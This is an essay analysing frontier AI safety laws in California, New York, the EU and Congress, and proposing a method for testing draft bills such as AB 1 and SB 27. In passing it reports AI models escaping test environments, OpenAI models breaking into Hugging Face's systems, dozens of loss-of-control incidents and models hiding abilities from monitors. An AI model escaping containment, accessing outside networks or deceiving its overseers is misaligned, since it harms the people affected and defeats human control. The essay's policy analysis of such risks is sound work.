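SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models within California's Government Operations Agency. According to Legiplex, a legislative database, the agency would have had to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency could have changed the number of computing operations in the definition, but not replaced compute with a different measure. Critics warned that this limit could make the bill obsolete, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

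An earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power, but legislators replaced it in September 2025 with a yearly report by the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The statute, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, tells the department to review three definitions and explains what each is for. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development. "Frontier developer" should cover developers of those models "who are themselves at the frontier", and "large frontier developer" should cover the well-resourced ones. In making its recommendations, the department must consider:

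- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and it must align with a federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government;
- whether developers can tell, before training or deploying a model, that the law will cover them;
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

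Three of these factors concern how easy a definition is to apply, and none concerns whether the excluded models are dangerous. The department could still raise the issue, because it must also consider the scientific literature and the act's purposes. But its instructions for all three definitions focus on the frontier, so a company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, some months behind the leaders, is not an obvious subject for the review.

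Even if the legislature ignores every recommendation, a judge could treat the words "themselves at the frontier" as evidence that legislators did not want to cover a retailer that lightly fine-tunes a very large open model. The statute is otherwise unclear about whether it covers such a retailer.

The department's advice is not binding. It sends a report to the legislature, but the definitions change only if both chambers pass a bill and the governor signs it. The statute sets no deadline for a reply and does not require a vote. The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows an annual duty with no end date, so the department could repeat the same advice every January without the legislature acting on it.

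The process is also slow. The department accepted comments only until 1 June 2026, for a first report due by 1 January 2027. An ordinary bill passed in response would take effect in January 2028, at least 19 months after the comments were submitted. A bill can take effect immediately only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems the month after comments closed. Even if the break-in had happened before the deadline, comments about it would not have helped much, because the review covers who is regulated, not what they must report.

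*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, is more positive. It calls the law "designed to evolve" and presents the review as protection against scope creep as more developers cross the compute threshold. That describes the aim correctly, but the law will change only if legislators act.

California's legislators may well act on the yearly report from SB 53's review. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that California and many other states pass hundreds of substantive bills a year. Congress has introduced many AI bills but enacted few. If a federal law copied SB 53's review, Congress would get the yearly report but could not be expected to use it.

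There is still a case for leaving updates to the legislature, as California did. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, and a company could reasonably object if the same office also decided whom the law covers. Elected legislators are more accountable for that choice. As a compromise, the statute could set a range for the compute threshold and let the Department of Technology, which does not enforce the law, change the threshold within that range. The range would also make lobbying the department less worthwhile.

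### The state's November 2026 report

In September 2026, before the scheduled review, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules after AI models had escaped from several test environments. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the idea of a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, CalMatters).

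The Government Operations Agency published its report on 18 November. It had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, among them Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. The recommendations, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), amount to a list of what SB 53 lacks:

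| SB 53 | November 2026 recommendation |
|---|---|
| Each large developer writes its own safety framework | The state sets baseline standards |
| No required audits | Independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment |
| Most kinds of incident count only after someone is harmed | Expanded incident reporting |
| No shutdown duty | Verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
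| No power to limit AI research | State power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input |

Most of these gaps were deliberate, so closing them would change the policy, not just fix the drafting. The main exception is incident reporting, where the harm requirement conflicts with the purpose stated in SB 53's findings.

The summary proposes baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". A bill that used those words would cover a two-person company selling a homework app, contrary to SB 53's aim of sparing smaller companies. To avoid this, legislators would need to set a threshold and keep it up to date.

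Newsom's order also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. California could therefore have qualified auditors before it requires frontier developers to hire them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on the recommendations after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators introduced the first bills in December.

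### Carnegie's study of implementation

A week before the state's report, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examined how California could make its existing law, SB 53, work. Their Carnegie Endowment study, *Trust but Verify*, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It lets companies design their own precautions and lets government check what they disclose.

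The study advises California to make three early decisions with the expectation that they will shape the state's approach for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Different bodies control these decisions, so the advice is easier to follow for some decisions than for others.

Only the legislature can change SB 53's scope. The law lists topics that a company's framework must cover, but it lets no agency set a minimum level of detail for any of them. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to require more. Officials could publish a sample framework as guidance, which careful companies might follow and others could ignore.

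Officials can already decide how to triage incident reports without new legislation. Staff at the Office of Emergency Services could decide in advance which facts warrant an immediate phone call, such as a model still running outside its developer's control. But triage cannot help with an incident that no company had to report. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues therefore also urge California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to build its capacity to evaluate models.

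Expertise is hard to separate from influence in this field, as the study's contributors illustrate. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds who served on the study's advisory group, now works at OpenAI. The study discloses all three moves, and none of them discredits its advice, but any agency that updates these laws will have to consult people with similar ties.

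### New York's rewrite

Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the chapter amendment 14 weeks later, nine months before the law takes effect, so no company ever had to comply with the original text. Few methods of correcting a law are both this fast and fully binding. But the governor and legislative leaders settle the changes in private, after public debate on the bill has ended. A governor who can veto the whole bill also has most of the bargaining power.

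The amendment replaced much of the act with California's structure.

| Subject | 2025 text | Amended text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Companies above set amounts of spending on training | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Clearer; leaves out rich companies with few sales |
| Distilled and purchased models | Covered in some cases | Not mentioned | Narrower |
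| Precautions | Reasonable safeguards, and no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a framework on listed topics | Clearer and much narrower |
| Incidents | Evidence of increased risk was enough | Most kinds require harm | Clearer and narrower |

New York's frontier AI law kept several differences from California's, including the 72-hour reporting deadline, the higher fines for later violations, the ownership statements, the exemption for academic research and a state department's power to write rules. Unlike California's law, it does not include whistleblower protection.

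The amendment partly addressed Hochul's objection. A company can now look up its revenue in its accounts and follow a list of topics when writing its framework. But much of the added clarity came from deleting the vague duties rather than defining them. The ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was one of the least specific parts of the original, but also one of the most protective. New York could have kept it and listed factors for judging a risk, such as the results of particular tests and whether the developer could withdraw the model.

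### How copying spreads errors

The same wording keeps appearing in new bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. According to Bullock, some of the Great American AI Act's transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53.

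When states' rules match, companies benefit because they can write one framework for several states, and a ruling by one state's courts can guide judges in the others. Where the rules still differ, many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard, as George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents might then become normal in California too.

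But New York copied California's mistakes along with its clearer text. The mistakes include the ambiguous clause about whose compute counts and the harm requirement for most incidents. New York and Illinois also share a penalty that depends on an undefined term. Three legislatures may now have to make corrections that one could have made before. If only one does, the states' laws will lose some of the consistency that justified the copying.

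The federal drafters copied more selectively. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares their text with the state laws and finds that the federal definition of a critical safety incident no longer requires actual harm. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face incident. The draft also drops the condition that the deaths or damage in a catastrophic risk come from a single incident, so a series of smaller attacks could qualify.

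Other changes would open new gaps. A company would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales would be exempt from even the lighter duties. The draft also omits the incident category for models that deceive their developers. A developer might not have to report a model that hid its abilities from the developer's monitors but neither escaped nor hurt anyone.

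California's definitions could also become harder to change if the federal government copied them. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align with a federal definition where the act's purposes allow. If Congress adopted California's threshold of 10^26 operations, the department would have a legal reason to recommend keeping it, even though the number came from California.

### The European Commission's powers

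The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission far more power over its threshold than any California official has. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when needed to keep up with the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It can also add to the benchmarks and other indicators for identifying models with systemic risk, so it does not have to rely on compute alone.

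The Commission makes such changes through a delegated act, a binding rule that amends or supplements part of a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect, whereas California's old threshold stays in place unless legislators act. The European approach suits a fast-moving technology better, but a poor decision can become law because nobody had time to oppose it.

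Issuing guidelines is faster than amending the law, but guidelines have less legal force. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines introduced the one-third criterion for modified models without any change to the act. They do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. Companies can still expect the Commission to follow its own guidelines, since it also enforces the rules for general-purpose models. California has no close equivalent. SB 53 does not prevent the Attorney General from explaining how the office reads the law, but a later Attorney General could take a different view.

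### A federal override that depends on a few words

The Great American AI Act, written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend many of these state efforts for three years. One section would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws about activities after a model's deployment. The suspension is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

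Most commentators expect the clause to displace the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. They disagree about how many other laws it would displace, and much of the disagreement is about the word "specifically". Bullock, who studies AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, found no existing preemption statute that uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He considers it narrower than "relating to", which would cover any law with a connection to the subject, and broader than "expressly regulates", which would cover only laws that name the subject.

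Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, and the Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same reasoning, a state rule for chatbot operators could be struck down if they could realistically comply only by retraining the model.

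Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock repeatedly leaves out the word "model". The draft defines a model as a set of weights and distinguishes it from an AI system. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is therefore developing a system, and the draft leaves regulating systems to the states. The post's example is Idaho's chatbot safety law, which an operator can comply with through disclosures, filters, account settings and human review, without changing any weights.

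This reply seems right about the text, because the word "model" appears throughout the relevant definitions and rules out the broadest reading of the clause. It does not fully answer the argument about slaughterhouses, because some state laws might still be impossible to obey without retraining. The post leaves this question open but predicts few such laws. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) presents this as a bigger problem, because it holds that all core safety work takes place during development.

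Part of the dispute is therefore about technology. Suppose a state prohibits chatbots from giving instructions for self-harm. If an output filter reliably blocks those instructions, the rule concerns deployment. If users can easily get around every filter and only retraining works, a court might decide that the rule regulates model development. A valid statute could therefore become preempted as the technology changes, even if its text stays the same.

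A court might also have to decide which parts of the frontier laws themselves survive. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents involving both released models and models they use internally. California could argue that reports about released models concern activities after deployment and should survive. If a court agreed, the state could still require reports about released models but not about unreleased ones, including at least one of the models in the Hugging Face incident.

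The scope of the exemption for "generally applicable" laws is also uncertain. LawAI (2025) found few cases that explain what the phrase would mean for AI and expects no clear answer for some years. The federal clause would last only three years, so it could expire before the courts settle what it covers.

Clearer wording could prevent much of this. Bullock suggests that if the sponsors want to replace only the state frontier laws, they should say so in an amendment. They could list the subjects that states may not regulate, such as safety frameworks, incident reports and audits for frontier models. They could also protect any law that a company can obey without changing a model's weights, though courts would still have to decide what was technically possible. Either change would give supporters of broad preemption less than they want, so the vagueness may be helping to preserve the compromise.

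The override would also limit who could correct mistakes. States could not enforce new rules on model development for three years, and the first federal recommendations on definitions would not be due until January 2028. The Commerce Department could write rules sooner, including on the "minimum quality" of safety frameworks, if its leaders wanted to. Bullock thinks losing future state laws would be more serious than losing existing ones, because he expects states to pass stronger measures as the risks become harder to deny.

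As of early December 2026, nobody had formally introduced the draft, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

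## Testing a draft before it becomes law

Many of the mistakes in SB 1047 and SB 53 were visible in the text before the final vote. A reader could have found several of them by using a calculator to test the text against a short list of real companies. Such mistakes would still be easy to correct in two bills introduced in California on 7 December 2026. AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would strengthen SB 53. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier AI research and make them wait before using new models in that research. Both bills build on the state's November report. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both bills, has asked readers to suggest improvements, according to Newsweek.

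### A procedure for reviewing a draft

A legislative aide or an outside reader could work through a bill in seven steps:

1. Write its purpose in one sentence, based on its findings or its sponsors' statements. Note which burdens are part of that purpose, so that nobody later counts them as side effects.
2. List real companies and models that the bill should cover and others that it should leave alone. Include some that are close to each threshold.
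3. Run each of them through the definitions.
4. For each duty, work out the cheapest way to comply and ask whether it would serve the purpose.
5. Change the facts. Halve the price of computing, assume a more efficient training method, or split a company in two.
6. Check every cross-reference, defined term and date.
7. Record each mismatch with a proposed wording and the cost of that wording. Then put the new wording through steps 3 to 6.

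The last instruction is easy to skip. A proposed wording is itself an amendment, so it has to pass the same three-question test as any other drafting fix.

### Whom AB 1 would cover

SB 53 left it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) points out. Most of what the public knows about such incidents therefore comes from voluntary disclosures. AB 1's purpose might be to let the state learn how dangerous frontier models are, and act, without depending on developers' goodwill.

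The bill would change both of SB 53's thresholds. The compute threshold for a frontier model would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the two bills. The heaviest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 sets its threshold at $500 million in revenue. Washenko (2026) notes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would cover more companies, so the wider scope is intended. At the chip speed and price used in the earlier cost examples, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million.

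| Company | Duties under SB 53 | Duties under AB 1 | Does AB 1 fit its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue that spends $150 million a year on frontier research and has trained a model above 10^26 | Lighter | Full | Yes; this closes a gap |
| Laboratory that spends $40 million a year and has trained one model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations | None | Lighter | Yes, if the lighter duties stay light |
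| Retailer with $10 billion in revenue that spends $14,000 fine-tuning an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 | None or full, depending on whose compute counts | None or lighter, if AB 1 keeps the same counting clause | Better than SB 53, but still doubtful |
| Company whose only model reasons at length and took 8 × 10^24 operations to train | None | None | No, if the model is dangerous |

Replacing the revenue threshold with one for research spending helps the retailer more than any rewording of SB 53's counting clause. Even if the original developer's compute counted toward the retailer's total, the retailer would spend far less than $100 million on frontier research. But the lower compute threshold would cover many more open models, so more companies could become subject to the lighter duties by fine-tuning one.

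Step 5 reveals a weakness in the spending test. Suppose a developer spends $80 million a year on computing for research and $30 million on staff. If the price of computing halves, the same research costs $70 million, and the developer is no longer subject to the full duties even though it is just as capable. Legislators could let an agency adjust the spending threshold each year for the price of computing, but the agency would need a reliable price index.

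### Incidents, evaluators and emergency orders

AB 1 would require developers to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says the bill would also extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that, besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has acknowledged 79 incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. A state office could handle eighty short reports, but officials would need a way to find the urgent ones.

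A reviewer should test AB 1's one-hour rule on the case that SB 53's emergency deadline does not cover, in which a thief has stolen a model's weights but has not yet hurt anyone. The faster deadline would help only if the new definition of an incident includes the theft itself.

The easiest way for a company to meet a one-hour deadline is to detect fewer problems. If the clock starts when software raises an alert, a company that monitors its models closely will miss more deadlines than one that hardly monitors them. Starting the clock only when a person reads the alert would let a company leave alerts unread over a weekend.

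AB 1 would also make developers assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. But a company learns what a model can do by running it, so unless AB 1 separates testing from use, a developer could break the law by doing the required assessment. SB 1047 had a similar problem with timing.

For the largest developers, the state would assign evaluators to work inside the company, which would prevent developers from gaming an audit by hiring the most lenient auditor. A company could still show the evaluators only a finished model and make the important decisions in meetings they did not attend, so the bill needs to list the records, systems and people they can reach. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all.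 No pressure*.

The Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. Hospitals and power companies may depend on the model when the order comes. SB 1047's final text required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and AB 1 could require the same of the officials who give the order.

### What SB 27 is meant to do

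Becker describes SB 27 as "a mechanism to pace AI development when capabilities outpace safety". CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes it as a bill to slow AI advances. Evidence that SB 27 would delay the next generation of models is therefore evidence that it would work as intended. Its unintended effects would be slowing the wrong companies, moving research elsewhere or discouraging safety work.

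*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the bill would work. The writers support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, which makes their long list of its faults more credible. The paper describes two limits that would start on 1 April 2027. A "very large frontier developer" could spend only a set percentage of its computing power on frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It also could not use a frontier model to automate such research for a set period after the last change to the model's weights. During that period, it could still train the model, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security.

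The bill leaves both numbers blank. Newsweek says the Office of Emergency Services would have the power to set the limits, while Focal News reports that the office would review and adjust them every quarter. Both accounts could be true if legislators write in the first limits and officials change them later. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before acting.

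A developer counts as very large if it has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Becker told reporters that the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but the definition doesn't measure speed or cap the number of companies. A sixth company would come under the bill as soon as it had spent enough. The rolling 12-month period is an improvement on SB 53, which uses the previous calendar year. Under the rolling period, a new company spending $250 million a month would reach the spending threshold after four months.

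### How a company could meet a percentage cap

Suppose the bill caps frontier research at 40% of a developer's computing power, a figure invented for this example. A developer uses 100 units of computing power a month, with 60 for frontier research, 30 for serving customers and 10 for safety. The bill's supporters want the developer to cut research to 40 units and move the other 20 to customers or safety.

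But the cap limits a fraction. If R is the computing used for research and T is the total, the rule is

R / T ≤ 0.4.

The developer can keep its research at R = 60 by adding 50 units of customer service, which raises T to 60 / 0.4 = 150. Every three units added outside research permit two more units of research. If the developer increased its other work from 40 units to 120, it could do 80 units of research, a third more than before the law.

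Chips are expensive and often scarce, so few companies could increase their computing power by 50% in a month. The cap would probably restrict companies at first and loosen as they grew. Meanwhile, it would reward them for selling more AI, perhaps at a loss, even though the bill is meant to slow the race.

The cap would also affect rivals unequally. A company that uses 60 units for research and 200 for everything else is at 23% and need not change anything. A laboratory that uses 19 of its 20 units for research is at 95% and would have to cut its research deeply or find customers, although it does less than a third as much research as the company. The difference would be larger if a conglomerate could count the computing behind its search engine or video site.

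Reclassifying work is cheaper than buying chips. The developer could record 20 units of research as product improvement, or describe tests of a new model's abilities as safety work. Lifland and colleagues identify another route, in which a start-up does the research with the large developer's models. The start-up has no cap or waiting period, and the developer can record the computing as service to a customer. The results may then reach the developer.

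The bill counts operations but lets each developer decide how to measure them, and a developer with a mix of chips can assign them to lower its reported research share. Suppose 60 of a developer's 100 units of work are research, and the chips that serve customers register 2.25 operations for the same useful work that registers as one on the research chips. The other 40 units are then counted as 90, and the reported research share falls from 60% to 40%.

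### Testing a redraft of the cap

A redraft could add a fixed ceiling:

*In any month, a very large frontier developer shall use no more than 40 percent of its computing operations, and no more than 40 units, for frontier AI research and development. Research that another party performs under an agreement to share the results counts as the developer's own. The Office of Emergency Services shall publish the method of counting operations.*

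| Developer's response | Research actually done | Reported share | Percentage cap alone | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts research by 20 units and serves more customers | 40 | 40 / 100 | Complies | Complies |
| Adds 50 units of customer service | 60 | 60 / 150 | Complies | Violates |
| Sells 20 units to a start-up that shares its results | 60 | 40 / 100 | Complies | Violates |
| Assigns chips to lower its reported share | 60 | 60 / 150 | Complies | Violates |
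| Records 20 units of research as product work | 60 | 40 / 100 | Appears to comply | Appears to comply |

The redraft stops three of the four ways around the cap, but it creates new problems. A single ceiling for every developer cuts research most at the companies that do the most of it and lets smaller rivals catch up, which could keep the race going. A ceiling based on each company's past use would instead preserve the current ranking. It would have to be based on months before December 2026, or companies could raise their allowance by doing more research now. Either ceiling would become less effective as methods improved, since 40 units would produce better models each year.

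The redraft reduces total error if SB 27's purpose is to slow frontier research. If legislators only want companies to balance research against other work, the original percentage is closer to what they mean, and the redraft's ceiling would be a new policy.

No definition will stop a company from mislabeling its work if nobody checks. According to Lifland and colleagues, independent evaluators would not have to verify the monthly reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator could not audit them before then. One of the post's writers sees a 50% chance that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027. On that forecast, verification would begin more than a year after the period the bill is most concerned with.

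### Small models and the waiting period

The post's main criticism is that the bill exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations from the waiting period, and perhaps from the cap. Training methods improve quickly, so a new model just below the threshold may be better at research than the older, larger models that a company could use after a wait of several months. A company could therefore automate its research with a series of small new models. The exemption might also take some developers out of the bill altogether, because only research on models above 10^25 counts toward the $1 billion.

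The waiting period could also discourage repairs. If the wait were 90 days, another invented figure, the developer of a model finished on 1 April could start using it on 30 June. Suppose the developer finds on 20 June that the model sometimes misreports the results of experiments, and fine-tunes it to stop. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so on a literal reading the repaired model must wait until 18 September, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to use the faulty one.

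Removing the restart rule would let a developer finish a weak model, let the waiting period run out, and then train it into a strong one. Limiting the compute used for repairs would not be enough to prevent this, because a small amount of fine-tuning can noticeably change a model's behavior, so someone would have to examine what the repair did.

### Dates, definitions and blanks

Checking cross-references turns up problems that arguments about policy would not reveal. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. That is less than three months before SB 27's cap is due to start. Unless the bill gets the two-thirds votes needed for immediate effect, it would take effect in January 2028, nine months after the start date in its text.

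The two bills also depend on each other's definitions. SB 27 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations. If SB 27 passed and AB 1 failed, the threshold for a frontier model would be 10^25 operations in one California law and 10^26 in another. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice, once for reports and once for whistleblowers, so an amendment that broadened only one definition would widen the gap between them.

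Numbers left blank in a draft need testing too. At a cap of 70%, the developer in the example would not have to change anything. SB 27's fines would be the greater of $1 million or an unspecified percentage of global revenue, per violation per day. At $1 million a day, a single continuing violation would cost $365 million a year. That is a large sum for a company that barely meets the $1 billion threshold, but less than 2% of a $20 billion research budget. The missing percentage will determine whether the largest companies obey the cap or pay the fines.

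A record of the remaining mismatches might look like this:

| Mismatch | Proposed wording | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1 may cover a retailer that lightly fine-tunes an open model | A modifier is a developer only if its own training exceeds a third of the original compute or 10^25 operations, whichever is lower | Misses cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards |
| AB 1's risk assessment may itself count as internal use | Running a model in an isolated environment only to assess it is not internal use | Some companies will stretch "assess" |
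| AB 1's one-hour deadline may punish monitoring | The hour starts when staff read an alert, or two hours after the alert if that is sooner | Companies need staff on duty day and night |
| SB 27 exempts research with small models | Both limits apply to models of any size | More records for very large developers; none for others |
| SB 27's wait discourages repairs | A repair does not restart the wait if an independent evaluator finds no improvement in AI research ability | Evaluators' time, and some disguised upgrades |
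| SB 27's cap starts before anyone can check it | The state may audit reports from the day the cap starts | Expert staff, and more people with access to trade secrets |

### Supporters and critics

The case for SB 27 rests on competition between developers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Becker, said that companies neglect basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind", as White reports. A limit that binds every leading developer would let each of them slow down without falling behind the others. This argument depends on how many developers the bill covers, so the exemptions for small models and outside start-ups weaken the reason for a cap.

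Lifland and colleagues hope the bill might gain a year at best, and fear that the final limits will be too weak and come too late. Mowshowitz endorses both bills and expects the sponsors to fix AB 1's technical problems. He would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He reports that the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon likes AB 1 but doubts SB 27's use of a fraction of compute as a limit. The example above partly supports this doubt.

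Another objection, that rules for frontier companies protect them from competition, does not apply to SB 27, which would restrict the largest companies and leave smaller ones free to catch up. It is a stronger objection to AB 1, because a laboratory that spends $14 million on a training run would have to meet a 24-hour reporting deadline with far fewer staff than OpenAI. The bills also face a risk from Congress. SB 27 regulates model development about as directly as a law can, and the draft Great American AI Act would suspend state laws that regulate it.

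### Whether review catches mistakes

California's committees already do some of this work. The Senate analysis of SB 1047 described existing law, including the general duty of ordinary care, before describing the bill. This order helps readers notice conflicts and duplication. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments to clarify the bill's language and scope, and printed the whole amended text with its analysis. Its staff still warned that some issues needed refinement before anyone could implement the bill.

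The results were mixed. Committee staff caught several errors in SB 1047, including the loophole for developers who copied their own models. But the Assembly committee made the shutdown duty less clear by simplifying it, and the August amendments introduced the faulty $10 million condition for derivatives. Staff warned that late changes to SB 53 had left outside testers unprotected, but legislators passed the bill anyway.

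These cases come from bills whose mistakes later became known, so they cannot show how often review succeeds, but they do suggest when it fails. Reviewers caught errors in text they had time to study, while several of the errors that remained came from amendments, some of them written in the last weeks of a session. If committees could not vote on an amendment until staff had tested it against the same list of companies, the vote would be delayed by a few days. In a session's final week, that delay might kill a bill, so legislators would need an exception for small corrections.

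A trial run would reveal other faults. Before SB 27's cap takes effect, the state could ask a few developers to complete a monthly report for a past month, counting operations by two methods. If the same company reported 35% by one method and 50% by the other, legislators would know they had to choose the method themselves. A regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out a rule under supervision before the usual penalties apply, could serve the same purpose. It would be less useful for finding evasion, because companies have little reason to look for loopholes until the limit constrains them.

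AI models could take over the mechanical steps, such as listing the terms a bill defines and finding those it uses but never defines. They could also suggest ways to comply cheaply that an aide might miss. Legislators would still have to decide whether a frontier AI law should cover a retailer. An aide should check the models' answers against the bill's text, since the best models come from the companies these bills would regulate.
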